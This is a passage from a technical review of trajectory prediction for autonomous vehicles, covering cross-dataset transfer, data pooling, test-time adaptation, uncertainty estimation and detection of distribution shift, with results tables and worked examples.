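Here $\tau$ runs from 0 at the start of the curve to 1 at its end, and the control points $w_n$ determine its shape. Yao's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving*, gives the details. The method represents five seconds of track as a degree-5 curve, which takes six control points instead of 50 positions. It represents each piece of lane as a cubic curve with four control points, however many points the dataset stored. For the forecast, the network outputs position, velocity and acceleration at three and six seconds, and the method fits a degree-6 curve to these values and the car's current position.

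Fitting a low-degree curve to a track assumes that real motion is smooth and that most of the jitter is measurement noise. The curve can't reproduce the jitter, so the network can't learn it. This may be of limited use for noisy tracks in rain, because tracking errors often drift, and the curve can still reproduce a slow drift.

### Training on one dataset and testing on the other

In *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025) compared their polynomial models with two conventional ones by training on Argoverse 2 and testing on Waymo, then doing the reverse. To make the datasets comparable, they gave every model five seconds of history, had it predict the next 4.1 seconds, and removed map details that Waymo lacks. This left 199,908 training scenes from Argoverse 2 and 472,235 from Waymo.

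One polynomial model, EP-Q, learns equally from all the road users in a scene, each in its own coordinate frame, as the conventional model QCNet does. The other, EP-F, concentrates on one target, as Forecast-MAE does. The table gives the average error, in metres, of the path each model ranked first. The figures are from Yao's thesis, which includes a QCNet retrained on Waymo with more of the map.

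| Model | Weights | Argoverse 2 → Argoverse 2 | Argoverse 2 → Waymo | Waymo → Waymo | Waymo → Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 7.6 million | 0.902 | 1.315 | 0.823 | 1.659 |
| Forecast-MAE | 1.9 million | 0.989 | 1.744 | 0.889 | 1.614 |
| EP-F | 0.3 million | 1.082 | 1.316 | 0.826 | 1.524 |
| EP-Q | 0.3 million | 1.161 | 1.139 | 0.821 | 1.464 |

Of the models trained on Argoverse 2, EP-Q was the least accurate on that dataset and the most accurate on Waymo. The curves explain only part of this result, because EP-F also uses them and did no better on Waymo than QCNet. Learning from every road user evidently matters too. Between models that use other road users in the same way, the curves lowered the error on Waymo by 13% (EP-Q compared with QCNet) and 25% (EP-F compared with Forecast-MAE).

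EP-Q's advantage also depends on the measure. Yao concludes that EP-Q had the strongest results of any model on this transfer, but QCNet's final error was lower when only the best of six predicted paths was counted (1.02 m against 1.15 m). QCNet also had the lower final error on the official Argoverse 2 test, which uses six-second forecasts (1.24 m against 1.68 m).

Errors rose by 78–102% when models trained on Waymo were tested on Argoverse 2. Yao and colleagues had expected these models to transfer better than those trained on Argoverse 2, because they had more than twice as much training data. EP-Q's error rose by 78% in this direction, but fell by 2% when the model was trained on Argoverse 2 and tested on Waymo.

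Yao and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, Waymo's designers picked vehicles that would make a hard-to-predict maneuver after the first 1.1 seconds, so the five seconds a model observes may already include the start of the maneuver. The vehicles did deviate less from a constant-velocity forecast after five seconds than after 1.1. Models trained on these easier cases may predict harder ones poorly. Second, Waymo's tracks are cleaner, and smoothing helps less when a model trained on clean data is tested on noisy data. The thesis gives a third possible reason, that the training settings had been tuned for Argoverse 2. No controlled experiment supports any of these explanations.

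The result is much less surprising when the test scenes stay fixed. The 78% figure compares EP-Q's error on Argoverse 2 with its error on the easier Waymo scenes. On the Argoverse 2 scenes, EP-Q had an error of 1.161 m after training on Argoverse 2 and 1.464 m after training on Waymo, an increase of 0.30 m, or 26%. On the Waymo scenes, training on Argoverse 2 instead of Waymo raised its error by 0.32 m, or 39%. By this measure, EP-Q, EP-F and Forecast-MAE all transferred slightly better from Waymo to Argoverse 2 than in the other direction. Only QCNet transferred worse from Waymo, and memory limits had forced the researchers to cut down the scenes it trained on.

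This comparison is imperfect because the Argoverse 2 models had trained on six-second forecasts. Even so, the larger dataset didn't make models transfer worse than the smaller one did. But it didn't replace local data, since every model's error on Argoverse 2 was at least 20% lower after training on Argoverse 2 scenes, even with fewer than half as many of them. The experiment changes cities, sensors, maps and traffic together, and neither the paper nor the thesis tests weather or light separately.

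### Pooling datasets

An obvious remedy for a model that does badly in places unlike its training data is to train it in more places. *UniTraj* converts nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and Waymo to a common format and trains models on each dataset and on all three together, which total about two million trajectories. The table gives the Brier-FDE of the largest model, MTR, when it uses two seconds of history to predict the next six seconds.

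| Training data | Trajectories | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 32,000 | 2.86 | 4.50 | 7.38 |
| Argoverse 2 | 180,000 | 3.72 | 2.08 | 4.68 |
| Waymo | 1,800,000 | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 |
| All three | 2,012,000 | 2.27 | 1.99 | 2.13 |

Pooling cut the error on nuScenes by 21%, enough for first place on that dataset's leaderboard at the time. It cut the error on Argoverse 2 by 4% and made no difference on Waymo, which supplied nine-tenths of the pool. AutoBot, a much smaller model, did not improve on Argoverse 2 (2.54 against 2.51), possibly because it lacks the capacity to use the extra data.

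The variety of the training data matters as well as its size. When the researchers drew 30,000 trajectories from each dataset, the Waymo sample still transferred best, followed by Argoverse 2. Waymo has about twice the share of turns, and pooling the datasets helped most on turns. On nuScenes, MTR's score improved from 8.13 to 2.98 for right-hand U-turns and from 4.85 to 2.82 for left turns.

On the hardest trajectories, those that a simple extrapolation missed by 50 m or more, the score improved only from 4.25 to 4.20. For stationary vehicles it worsened slightly, from 2.15 to 2.23, despite the paper's statement that the pooled model was better on every type of trajectory.

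A more important limitation is that the pool contains training data from all three test datasets. The results therefore show that outside data can help in a place where some local data exist. Testing how well predictions carry over to a new place would require training on two datasets and testing on the third, which the main comparison doesn't do.

*UniTraj* tests prediction in new places by comparing cities, though without pooling their data. It trained AutoBot on 10,000 samples from one city at a time, all from the planning dataset nuPlan. In Pittsburgh, the model trained there scored 2.4, the one trained in Boston scored 4.1, and the one trained in Singapore, where people drive on the left, scored 4.9. *UniTraj* does not report results separately by weather or light.

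*Beyond Features* (2025) adds rural roads and compares two QCNet models. One was trained only on a dataset that includes rural driving and speeds up to 150 km/h, and the other was trained first on Argoverse 2 and then on that dataset. The second model did significantly better on Argoverse 2, so the later rural training hadn't erased what it learned from city driving. On each dataset, the model trained only on that dataset was still the most accurate. Here too, the dataset and the road type change together.

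### What more data can't supply

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, the largest experiment on scale, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo (2025) trained a family of transformers on up to 447,000 hours of driving, almost 270 times the length of Shifts. The training loss fell as a power law of computing power, so each tenfold increase cut it by roughly the same proportion. Distance errors fell along with the loss. The best way to use ten times the computing power was to make the model about 4.3 times larger and use the rest to train on more data. With the same computing power, the best language model would be about 50 times larger than the best driving model. The researchers suggest this is partly because driving models need more examples to learn uncommon situations.

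A larger dataset should help with rare conditions by including more examples of them. If only 0.1% of those hours were on snow, that would be 447 hours, about twice the total length of all the wet scenes in Shifts. But Baniodeh and colleagues give San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles as example cities, and it hardly ever snows there. The model's inputs are also limited to the road layout, traffic lights and tracks, so more data can only make its average over dry and icy roads more precise. To predict differently for each, the model needs an input that distinguishes them, such as a weather label or a friction estimate.

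### Estimating in advance which data will transfer

Pooling all available datasets takes a lot of resources, and the wrong data can make a model worse. In *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings* (June 2026), Westny, Axelsson and colleagues tried to estimate how well training on one dataset prepares a model for another, without training a predictor for each pair.

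They trained one network on 24 datasets to compress each road user's motion and surroundings into 32 numbers, from which it had to reconstruct the past and predict the future. They then summarised each dataset as a bell-shaped distribution over those numbers. With $P$ as the distribution of the test data and $Q$ that of the training data, they measured the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

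$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\int P(z)\ln\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}\,dz$$

The divergence is large when the test data contain situations that are rare in the training data. If half the test scenes are turns but only 1% of the training scenes are, the divergence is 1.61. If the datasets swap roles, it falls to 0.64, because a model trained on plenty of turns and straight driving can handle a test set that is nearly all straight driving. Real datasets show the same asymmetry. The divergence was 358 for training on Waymo and testing on nuScenes, and 36,602 for the reverse. This agrees with *UniTraj's* finding that models trained on Waymo transfer to nuScenes much better than models trained on nuScenes transfer to Waymo.

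As a check, Westny and colleagues trained a reduced QCNet on each dataset and tested it on the other 23, giving 552 pairs. The rank correlation between divergence and minADE was 0.81, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the pairs.

Some of that agreement may be easy to get. Five of the 24 sets contain only pedestrians, and few people would train a motorway predictor on those. The ratio of average speeds in the two datasets, computed without a neural network, reached 0.62 by itself. Errors in metres are also larger where traffic is fast, whatever the training data. A developer choosing data for one city needs the ranking to hold within a single test dataset, which an overall correlation doesn't guarantee.

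The study compares whole datasets and doesn't sort them by weather or light. Pooling the datasets may also add less variety of weather than one would expect, because ten of the 24 come from drones, which need good flying conditions. A developer could apply the study's divergence measure to the wet and dry scenes of Shifts. But a small divergence would not prove that transfer is safe, because drivers may respond differently in situations that look alike.

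### Causes that should hold everywhere

A model may learn that cars slow down near a certain arrangement of lanes because that arrangement happens to be common at junctions in its training city. Causal methods try to make the model rely instead on features $c$ that actually influence the driver. They assume that

$$p_e(y\mid c)=p(y\mid c)\quad\text{for every environment } e$$

where an environment could be a city or a type of weather. Physics-guided methods make a similar assumption about the equations of motion, which don't change at a city boundary.

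*A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (Zong, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) combines the two. Its network encodes the map as a list of features and designates the first half as invariant. During training, the network makes one forecast with all the features and another with the second half replaced by random noise, and is penalized if the forecasts differ. This pushes the information needed for the forecast into the first half.

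The decoder starts from the bicycle model, which treats a car as having one front and one rear wheel:

$$\dot x=v\cos\theta,\qquad \dot y=v\sin\theta,\qquad \dot\theta=\frac{v\tan\delta}{L},\qquad \dot v=a$$

Here $v$ is the speed, $\theta$ the heading, $\delta$ the steering angle, $L$ the distance between the wheels and $a$ the acceleration. Six small networks, one for each candidate path, estimate the rates of turning and acceleration. An attention layer then adjusts the paths to the scene.

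The model was trained on nuPlan data from Pittsburgh and tested on nuScenes data from Boston and Singapore. Its minADE was 0.90 m, compared with 1.04 m for Wayformer, the best of eight other methods. Its miss rate was 40%, compared with 47% for the next best method. When the model was trained on a tenth of the Waymo dataset and tested on nuPlan, its advantage in minADE was smaller (0.72 m against 0.75 m), and the miss rates were almost equal (31.5% and 31.7%). With more varied training data, Wayformer may already have learned much of what the added structure provides. Both tests change the city and the dataset, but not the weather or lighting.

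The model probably has not separated causes from coincidences. In the first test, all the training data came from one city, so they could not show which features would stay the same in another. The random noise trains the model to predict without half of its map features, which may help simply by discouraging reliance on details. The results also depend on the half-and-half split. In Zong and colleagues' comparison, the minADE was 0.85 m when half the features were treated as invariant, but 1.00 m at 40% and 0.97 m at 60%. They ran this comparison on nuScenes, the dataset that was supposed to be unseen, so the test data may have influenced the choice of split.

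Friction exposes a deeper problem with the invariance assumption. The bicycle model describes where a car goes if its wheels roll without slipping, and it places no limit on turning or braking. A real car has to satisfy

$$\sqrt{a^2+(v\dot\theta)^2}\le\mu g$$

because the tyres share one supply of grip between braking and cornering. Take a car on a bend of 50 m radius at 30 km/h. Cornering uses 1.4 m/s² of its grip. On a dry road with $\mu=0.7$, the driver can still brake at 6.7 m/s², but on snow with $\mu=0.2$ only 1.4 m/s² is left. Zong and colleagues' equations have no $\mu$, so they accept the same forecasts on both surfaces.

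Snow changes the friction of the road, which the model leaves out, but not the laws of motion. If $c$ doesn't include friction, $p_e(y\mid c)$ is an average over road surfaces, and it changes whenever slippery roads become more common, even if the response to any given friction stays the same. Adding friction to the causes could restore the assumption. The learned accelerations would also have to depend on friction, since a network trained on dry roads learns how hard people brake there and would predict stopping distances that are too short for snow.

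Zong and colleagues acknowledge that the bicycle model may not capture the dynamics of real vehicles and plan to use a more sophisticated one. A better model would help only if the car could also estimate the friction under other vehicles. Even then, no tyre model accounts for how drivers on snow change their following distance and react more slowly.

### Learning from each vehicle's recent past

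A predictor doesn't need anyone to label its mistakes. Three seconds after a three-second forecast, the tracker has recorded where the vehicle went. Park, Jeong and colleagues, in *T4P*, use this to keep training the network while the car drives:

1. Before deployment, the network learns two tasks with a shared encoder. One is ordinary forecasting. The other is to fill in pieces of tracks and lanes that the researchers have masked.
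2. In use, the system goes back to the scene one forecast length ago, for which the true paths are now known.
3. It masks random pieces of the past tracks, the true future paths and the lanes in that scene, and measures how well the network reconstructs them.
4. It also measures the error of the network's best forecast for that scene and updates the weights to reduce both errors.
5. Each tracked road user has its own list of learned numbers, which starts as a copy of the average for its class (such as car or cyclist). The updates change this list for as long as the road user stays in view, so it can come to reflect a habit such as braking late.
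6. The updated network forecasts the current scene. When the scene ends, the system averages the lists by class and uses the averages for road users in the next one.

The reconstruction task keeps a few recent examples from degrading the network. When a model trained on nuScenes was adapted to Lyft data using forecast errors alone, its minADE was 0.86 m if only the decoder was updated and 0.94 m if every layer was updated. Adding the reconstruction task lowered the error with every layer updated to 0.78 m.

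The next table gives minADE in metres without adaptation, with MEK (an earlier method that updates only the last layer), and with T4P. The Interaction dataset consists of drone recordings from four countries.

| Training → test | Forecast | No adaptation | MEK | T4P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction → Lyft | 3 s | 1.39 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Interaction → nuScenes | 3 s | 1.05 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| nuScenes → Waymo | 3 s | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
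| nuScenes → Lyft | 6 s | 1.12 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| Waymo → nuScenes | 6 s | 1.15 | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| Waymo → Lyft | 6 s | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.55 |

The gains are largest for models trained on Interaction, and only 12–14% for those trained on Waymo. On one graphics card, T4P ran at ten frames per second or more even when it updated at every step. All these tests change the dataset, and none isolates the effect of weather or lighting.

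T4P must observe a vehicle for some time to learn about it. When Park and colleagues cut scenes in the Interaction-to-Lyft test from an average of about 20 seconds to about three, the error rose from 0.39 to 0.75 m and the individual lists no longer helped. Cars that appear late out of fog or pass in the opposite direction may be out of view before the system has learned anything about them.

The delay also matters when conditions change suddenly. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 42 m in three seconds and 83 m in six, so it could cross an icy bridge before receiving its first complete correction. T4P is better suited to conditions that last, such as an afternoon of snow.

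T4P's most serious weakness in bad weather is that it treats the paths recorded by the car's own tracker as correct. If heavy rain makes stationary cars appear to the tracker to swerve, T4P will train the network to predict swerves. The experiments could not reveal this problem because their delayed paths came from the datasets. In nuScenes, for instance, human annotators had marked the vehicles.

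### Smaller updates and switching models

In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (November 2026), Fang, Cui and colleagues tested their method, P²-TTA, on fog, brightness changes and sensor noise. P²-TTA adapts planners that work from sensor data. It predicts the self-driving car's own path, so the results are only indirect evidence about forecasting other vehicles.

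P²-TTA changes only the scale and shift settings of selected normalisation layers, which make up 0.11% of a model's parameters on average. The update is based partly on how uncertain the perception outputs are, since fog makes them less certain. But a network can become more certain and still be wrong, so the method also compares the car's current position with the one an earlier plan predicted. It limits how far each setting can move from its recent average and discards any update that doesn't reduce the error on that earlier plan.

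Under severe corruption, adaptation on average recovered 36% of the lost path accuracy and reversed 30% of the increase in collision rate. If fog had raised a path error from 1 m to 2 m, a 36% recovery would bring it to 1.64 m, so most of the added error would remain. The corruptions were artificial, and the planners did not control the recorded car.

Low-rank adaptation is another way to keep updates small. It leaves a layer's weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds a correction:

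$$W'=W+BA$$

If $W$ is 256 × 256, it has 65,536 weights. With $B$ of size 256 × 4 and $A$ of size 4 × 256, the correction has 2,048, about 3% as many. A fleet operator could keep one such correction for snow and another for a particular city, and remove either without changing the original model. This assumes that the new condition needs only a simple change to what the network already does. That might be true of adapting to gentler braking, but might not be true of learning to use an input the network has always ignored. There seems to be no published test of low-rank adaptation on vehicle prediction in real bad weather.

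A removable correction is useful because adaptation can erase what a model learned earlier. Westny and colleagues took models trained on each of five datasets, retrained them on each of the other four, and then tested them on their original data. The models generally lost more accuracy when the two datasets differed more, with a rank correlation of 0.73 over 20 pairs. A model that adapts to a week of snow could therefore predict less accurately on dry roads once the snow melts.

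Switching between complete models avoids this, provided the system picks the right one. Wirthmüller and colleagues' fleet design switches by downloading parameters for the current conditions. Another system, APE, chooses case by case between a neural predictor and a constant-velocity rule. It did very badly in Zong and colleagues' tests on new cities, with a minADE of 3.66 m on nuScenes against Wayformer's 1.04 m. The researchers suggest that the constant-velocity rule can't follow a curve, so when the neural predictor fails on an unfamiliar turn, both of APE's forecasts are bad.

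That comparison is probably unfair to APE. Its Brier-FDE and minFDE are both 9.214 m, which is possible only if the scored path always had probability 1. APE apparently output a single path, while the other methods were scored on the best of six. The objection to the simple rule still holds, because switching models can do no better than the best model available. Switching also requires the system to detect that its usual model has become unreliable before the forecast goes wrong.

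## Detecting when a prediction should not be trusted

A forecast can be uncertain even when the model is working well, so a wide spread of predicted paths doesn't prove that the model has become unreliable.

### Uncertain futures and unfamiliar conditions

A car waiting at a T-junction without indicating may turn either way. A model trained on thousands of such junctions can give each turn the right probability, but it cannot determine which one the car will take, and more training data would not help. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned. A model trained only on dry city streets may have high epistemic uncertainty about how cars move on a snowy mountain road, and training on recordings from such roads would reduce it. A planner can allow for both turns at the junction, but on the mountain road every predicted path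 may be wrong.

The usual way to estimate a model's ignorance is to train an ensemble, a set of networks that start from different random weights. Training pushes the networks towards the same answers on familiar data, but nothing forces them to agree elsewhere. *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and trajectory optimisation* (2025) splits the variance of a forecast position into two parts:

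$$\sigma^2=\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sigma_i^2}_{\text{uncertain future}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(\mu_i-\mu)^2}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ are the mean and variance that network $i$ forecasts, and $\mu$ is the average of the $M$ means. Suppose five networks forecast how far a car will move sideways. At the T-junction, each gives a mean of 0 m and a standard deviation of 10 m, so the first term is 100 and the second is 0. On an unfamiliar bend, each gives a standard deviation of 1 m, but the means are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 m, so the first term is 1 and the second is 8. A warning based on the total variance would go off at the familiar junction but not at the bend.

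Variance is a poor way to describe a choice between separate paths, so *Stochasticity in Motion* (2024) uses entropy instead. It subtracts the average entropy of the individual networks' forecasts from the entropy of their combined forecast. If two networks both give left and right a probability of 50%, both entropies are 0.69 and the difference is 0. If one network gives left a probability of 100% and the other gives right 100%, the combined entropy is still 0.69 but the average is 0. The difference is then 0.69, so all of the uncertainty comes from disagreement between the networks.

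Ensembles can miss prediction errors caused by weather. In the amber light example, suppose the networks were trained on dry roads and a car approaches on snow exactly as cars do on dry asphalt. The input is familiar, so all the networks agree on the same wrong forecast, an 80% chance that the car carries on. Any detector that uses only the tracks and the map has the same limit, because it can flag unusual inputs but not drivers' unusual responses to ordinary ones.

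### Retention curves

The Shifts baselines give each vehicle a single uncertainty score. Malinin and colleagues average the log-probabilities that the networks assign to each path, then average over the five best paths and reverse the sign. They also tried subtracting the standard deviation of the log-probabilities, which directly penalises disagreement between the networks. The plain average mixes both kinds of uncertainty, since a path can have a low probability either because many futures are plausible or because the scene is unfamiliar.

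To test whether such a score identifies bad forecasts, they use a retention curve. They replace the most uncertain prediction with the true path, which has no error, and recompute the average error over the whole dataset. Then they replace the next most uncertain, and so on. Suppose four predictions have errors of 4, 3, 2 and 1 m:

| Predictions kept | Average error, largest errors replaced first | Average error, smallest errors replaced first |
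|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.50 m | 2.50 m |
| 3 | 1.50 m | 2.25 m |
| 2 | 0.75 m | 1.75 m |
| 1 | 0.25 m | 1.00 m |
| 0 | 0 m | 0 m |
| Area under the curve | 0.94 | 1.56 |

A smaller area is better. Replacing predictions in random order gives a straight line on average, and the area under it is half the initial error, or 1.25 here.

The area falls when either the uncertainty score or the forecasts improve. Dividing it by the area for a random order roughly separates the two effects. The next table gives this ratio for the full Shifts test set, using the probability-weighted average error. It includes the HiVT model of Wiederer and colleagues, who trained a small extra network to estimate the size of each forecast's error.

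| Model | Average error | Retention area | Area as a share of random |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC, single | 1.164 m | 0.293 | 50% |
| BC, ensemble of five | 1.082 m | 0.258 | 48% |
| DIM, single | 1.618 m | 0.458 | 57% |
| DIM, ensemble of five | 1.490 m | 0.411 | 55% |
| HiVT with error estimator | 1.072 m | 0.232 | 43% |

A perfect ranking of HiVT's errors would have an area of 0.190, which is 35% of the area for a random ranking, so the error estimator achieves most of the possible improvement. An ensemble cut the BC area by 12%, but more than half of that reduction came from better forecasts. The ensemble's five networks also take five times as long to run as one, whereas the two reliability modules that Wiederer and colleagues added to HiVT increased its running time by 5%.

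The 2021 competition ranked entries by the same kind of area, with negative log-likelihood as the error. Using an ensemble lowered this area by 18% for BC but raised it by 6% for DIM. The runner-up, by Pustynnikov and Eremeev, had an area only a quarter of the BC ensemble's. However, its area was 34% of what a random order would give, compared with 32% for the BC ensemble, so nearly all of the gain came from more accurate forecasts rather than better estimates of which forecasts to trust.

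Training can also tie uncertainty to error more directly. Kose, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Multimodal Trajectory Prediction via Error Aligned Uncertainty Optimization*, classify each forecast in a training batch as accurate or inaccurate and as certain or uncertain. They then add a penalty that grows with the share of forecasts that are accurate but uncertain, or inaccurate but certain. On Shifts, this raised the correlation between uncertainty and error by 17% and 19% for the two baselines and lowered the average error by 2% and 5%.

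### Recognising shifted scenes

A method that estimates prediction error well may still detect distribution shift poorly. For a model trained on Moscow data, a car at a busy Moscow junction is familiar but can be hard to predict, while a parked car in Tel Aviv is unfamiliar but easy to predict. Researchers measure detection by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random shifted case a higher score than a random in-distribution one, which is 50% for a detector that guesses.

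| Method | AUROC on the Shifts test set |
|---|---|
| DIM, ensemble and single | 50.9% and 51.8% |
| BC, ensemble and single | 52.1% and 52.8% |
| HiVT with error estimator | 52.3% |
| Gaussian process (Pustynnikov and Eremeev) | 54.0% |
| Latent Gaussian mixture (Wiederer and colleagues) | 56.8% |
| Gradient method (*Forecasting the Past*) | 71.0% |

The error estimator that ranked errors well is close to guessing when used to detect shifted scenes. The ensembles do slightly worse than single networks. Malinin and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about the future may dominate the score in both familiar and shifted scenes. Their results for another Shifts task, forecasting air temperature, support this. An ensemble's total variance detected shifted data with an AUROC of 66%, while a measure of disagreement among its members reached 80%. Total variance was slightly better at identifying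 bad forecasts.

The latent Gaussian mixture scores each vehicle without using the forecast. HiVT's encoder summarises the vehicle and its surroundings as 128 numbers, and Wiederer and colleagues fitted a mixture of six Gaussians to these summaries in the training data. A vehicle gets a high score if its summary is improbable under the mixture. Using a version of HiVT with a fixed forecast variance raised the AUROC to 59.3%. However, the mixture is a poor guide to forecast error, with a retention area of 0.440 against 0.536 for a random order, so Wiederer and colleagues run it alongside the error estimator.

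### Forecasting the past

In April 2026, De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis published a detector that improved considerably on these results. The obvious sign of an unreliable predictor is a large error, but the car can't measure the error of a forecast until the future has happened. *Forecasting the Past* gets round this by forecasting something the car has already observed:

1. Start with a trained predictor and freeze its encoder, so the real forecasts don't change.
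2. Split each observed track in two. In Shifts, the first part has 12 positions and the second has 13. Interpolate both to the lengths the network expects.
3. Train a new decoder to forecast the second part from the first, with negative log-likelihood as the loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{past}}$.
4. In use, make this forecast for each vehicle and compute the loss against the recorded second part.
5. Compute how steeply the loss changes with $h_L$, the input to the decoder's last layer. The score is the length of that gradient:

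$$S=\lVert\nabla_{h_L}\mathcal{L}_{\text{past}}\rVert_2$$

The method computes a gradient as if it were about to train the network, but it never updates any weights.

Two forecasts can have nearly the same loss but very different gradients. Suppose one forecast is 2 m off and has a standard deviation of 2 m, while another is 0.97 m off and has a standard deviation of 0.5 m. Leaving out a constant, the loss is about 1.19 for both. The gradient with respect to the forecast position is the error divided by the variance, which is 0.5 for the cautious forecast and 3.9 for the confident one. The gradient may therefore respond to confident mistakes that don't stand out in the loss, though the paper doesn't test this explanation.

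An ablation on Shifts compares the method with two networks that reconstruct the track, one from the full track and the other from a track with random gaps.

| Task | Loss | Gradient, all weights | Gradient, encoder output | Gradient, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the full track | 50.0% | 57.3% | 56.3% | 50.6% |
| Fill random gaps | 49.0% | 57.5% | 56.1% | 50.5% |
| Forecast the second half | 51.0% | 58.7% | 60.2% | 71.3% |

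The loss does not work as a detector for any of the three tasks. Only forecasting combined with the last-layer gradient exceeds 61%. The paper reports that this combination beats the two reconstruction tasks by more than 20 points, but that figure compares only last-layer gradients. The best result for either reconstruction task is 57.5%, about 14 points below forecasting with the last-layer gradient.

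On Argoverse, where the researchers removed certain manoeuvres from the training data, the method reached 71% for right turns, 70% for left turns and 79% for high speeds. But the unfamiliar manoeuvres often had smaller gradients than the familiar ones, the reverse of the result on Shifts. The researchers suspect that training had not converged after they removed so much data, and results on Argoverse also varied more between runs. A reversal like this is a serious problem in a car because the developer would need examples of the shift to know whether small or large gradients should trigger a warning. If the 71% for right turns depends on treating small gradients as the warning sign, a detector that warned of large ones would score 29%, which is worse than guessing.

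### What an AUROC of 71% means in use

AUROC summarises performance across all possible warning thresholds, so it doesn't determine how many false alarms a car would get. For a rough estimate, suppose that 100 of every 1,000 forecasts are for shifted conditions, and that the scores of familiar and shifted forecasts follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 71%, the centres of those curves are 0.78 standard deviations apart.

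| Threshold | Shifted forecasts flagged | Familiar forecasts flagged | Share of warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 5% of familiar forecasts | 19 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 30% |
| Flags 80% of shifted forecasts | 80 of 100 | 471 of 900 | 15% |
| Flags 95% of shifted forecasts | 95 of 100 | 725 of 900 | 12% |

With the strictest threshold, the detector catches a fifth of the shifted forecasts, and most of its warnings are false. It is much better than the latent Gaussian mixture, which would catch about 8% at the same false-alarm rate, but it is still too weak for a car to act on a single vehicle's score.

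Weather affects many vehicles for a long time, so a car could average scores across vehicles and over time. If 25 scores were independent, their average would separate a shifted period from a familiar one with an AUROC above 99%, under the same assumptions. Real scores are not independent, because nearby vehicles share a road and each vehicle's scores change little from moment to moment. Averaging over several minutes and many vehicles could still be far more useful than a single score, which has an AUROC of 71%. *Forecasting the Past* doesn't report such a test.

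### Weather or a new city?

The 71% doesn't show that the detector recognises bad weather. All the shifted test scenes come from new cities, and at most about 21% of them are wet. If $w$ is the wet share, the overall AUROC is

$$A=(1-w)A_{\text{dry}}+wA_{\text{wet}}$$

where $A_{\text{dry}}$ and $A_{\text{wet}}$ measure how well the detector separates dry and wet scenes in the new cities from dry scenes in Moscow. Even if it recognised every wet scene perfectly, $A_{\text{dry}}$ would have to be at least 63% to give 71% overall. If wet scenes supplied 34% of the forecasts, the upper estimate from earlier, $A_{\text{dry}}$ would still have to be 56%. The detector must therefore respond to something other than rain or snow. It might not respond to weather at all, since a detector that recognised only the change of city could score 71% on wet and dry scenes alike.

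It might not even recognise unfamiliar roads. In the earlier invented example, 45% of the vehicles in Moscow and 30% of those in the new cities were stationary. A detector that scored every moving vehicle above every stationary one would have an AUROC of 57.5% on that mix, slightly above the latent Gaussian mixture's result on the real data. Researchers could check for this effect by comparing only vehicles with the same manoeuvre tag. For weather, they could use the comparison within Moscow suggested earlier.

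### Monitoring errors as they become known

Once the true paths are known, forecast errors can reveal a change that the inputs don't, such as drivers braking earlier on snow. But errors also rise in normal driving. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, found that errors tend to alternate between a low and a high mode as the traffic changes, so a fixed threshold would raise false alarms at complicated junctions.

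Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, instead compare each block of 50 errors with the pattern of errors in familiar driving, including how errors follow one another. If $D_k$ is the difference for block $k$, a running total accumulates the evidence:

$$W_k=\max(0,\;W_{k-1}+D_k-\zeta)$$

The allowance $\zeta$ roughly equals the average difference in familiar driving, so the total normally stays near zero. The alarm goes off when the total exceeds a threshold. With $\zeta=0.05$ and a threshold of 0.5, a lasting difference of 0.15 would trigger the alarm at the sixth block.

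When set to catch 95% of the shifted cases, this method raised false alarms for 24% of familiar cases on motorway recordings, 31% on nuScenes and 39% in dense traffic in Beijing. These rates are much lower than those of the other methods Guo and Su tested, but the shifts were artificial. They moved the observed positions by about half a metre on average, which raised the prediction error by 148%. They intended this to represent hazards such as snow-covered roads, yet errors in the SWIFT experiments were only 12–15% higher in snow than in sunshine. An alarm that detects a 148% rise could easily miss one that small. The alarm is also slow, because it has to wait for the true paths and then needs five seconds to fill a block at ten errors per second.

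### Error bounds from past errors

Conformal prediction puts a bound on the error of each forecast without needing to know why the model makes mistakes. The basic version uses a calibration set of forecasts whose true paths are known. For a bound that should hold 90% of the time, one sorts the $n$ calibration errors and takes the one ranked

$$\lceil 0.9\,(n+1)\rceil$$

With 99 calibration errors, the radius for 90% coverage is the 90th smallest error. If that is 3.2 m, the car draws a circle of that radius around each predicted position. If the new case is like the calibration cases, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, which puts the true position inside the circle. This holds for any predictor, though a bad one gets larger circles. On motorway data, *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware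 Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) found that calibration brought coverage, the share of true positions inside the bounds, close to its 95% target.

The guarantee holds on average over cases, not for a particular scene, as *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) notes for its own bounds. If 90% of vehicles drive straight and 10% turn, coverage of 95% for those driving straight and 45% for those turning still averages 90%.

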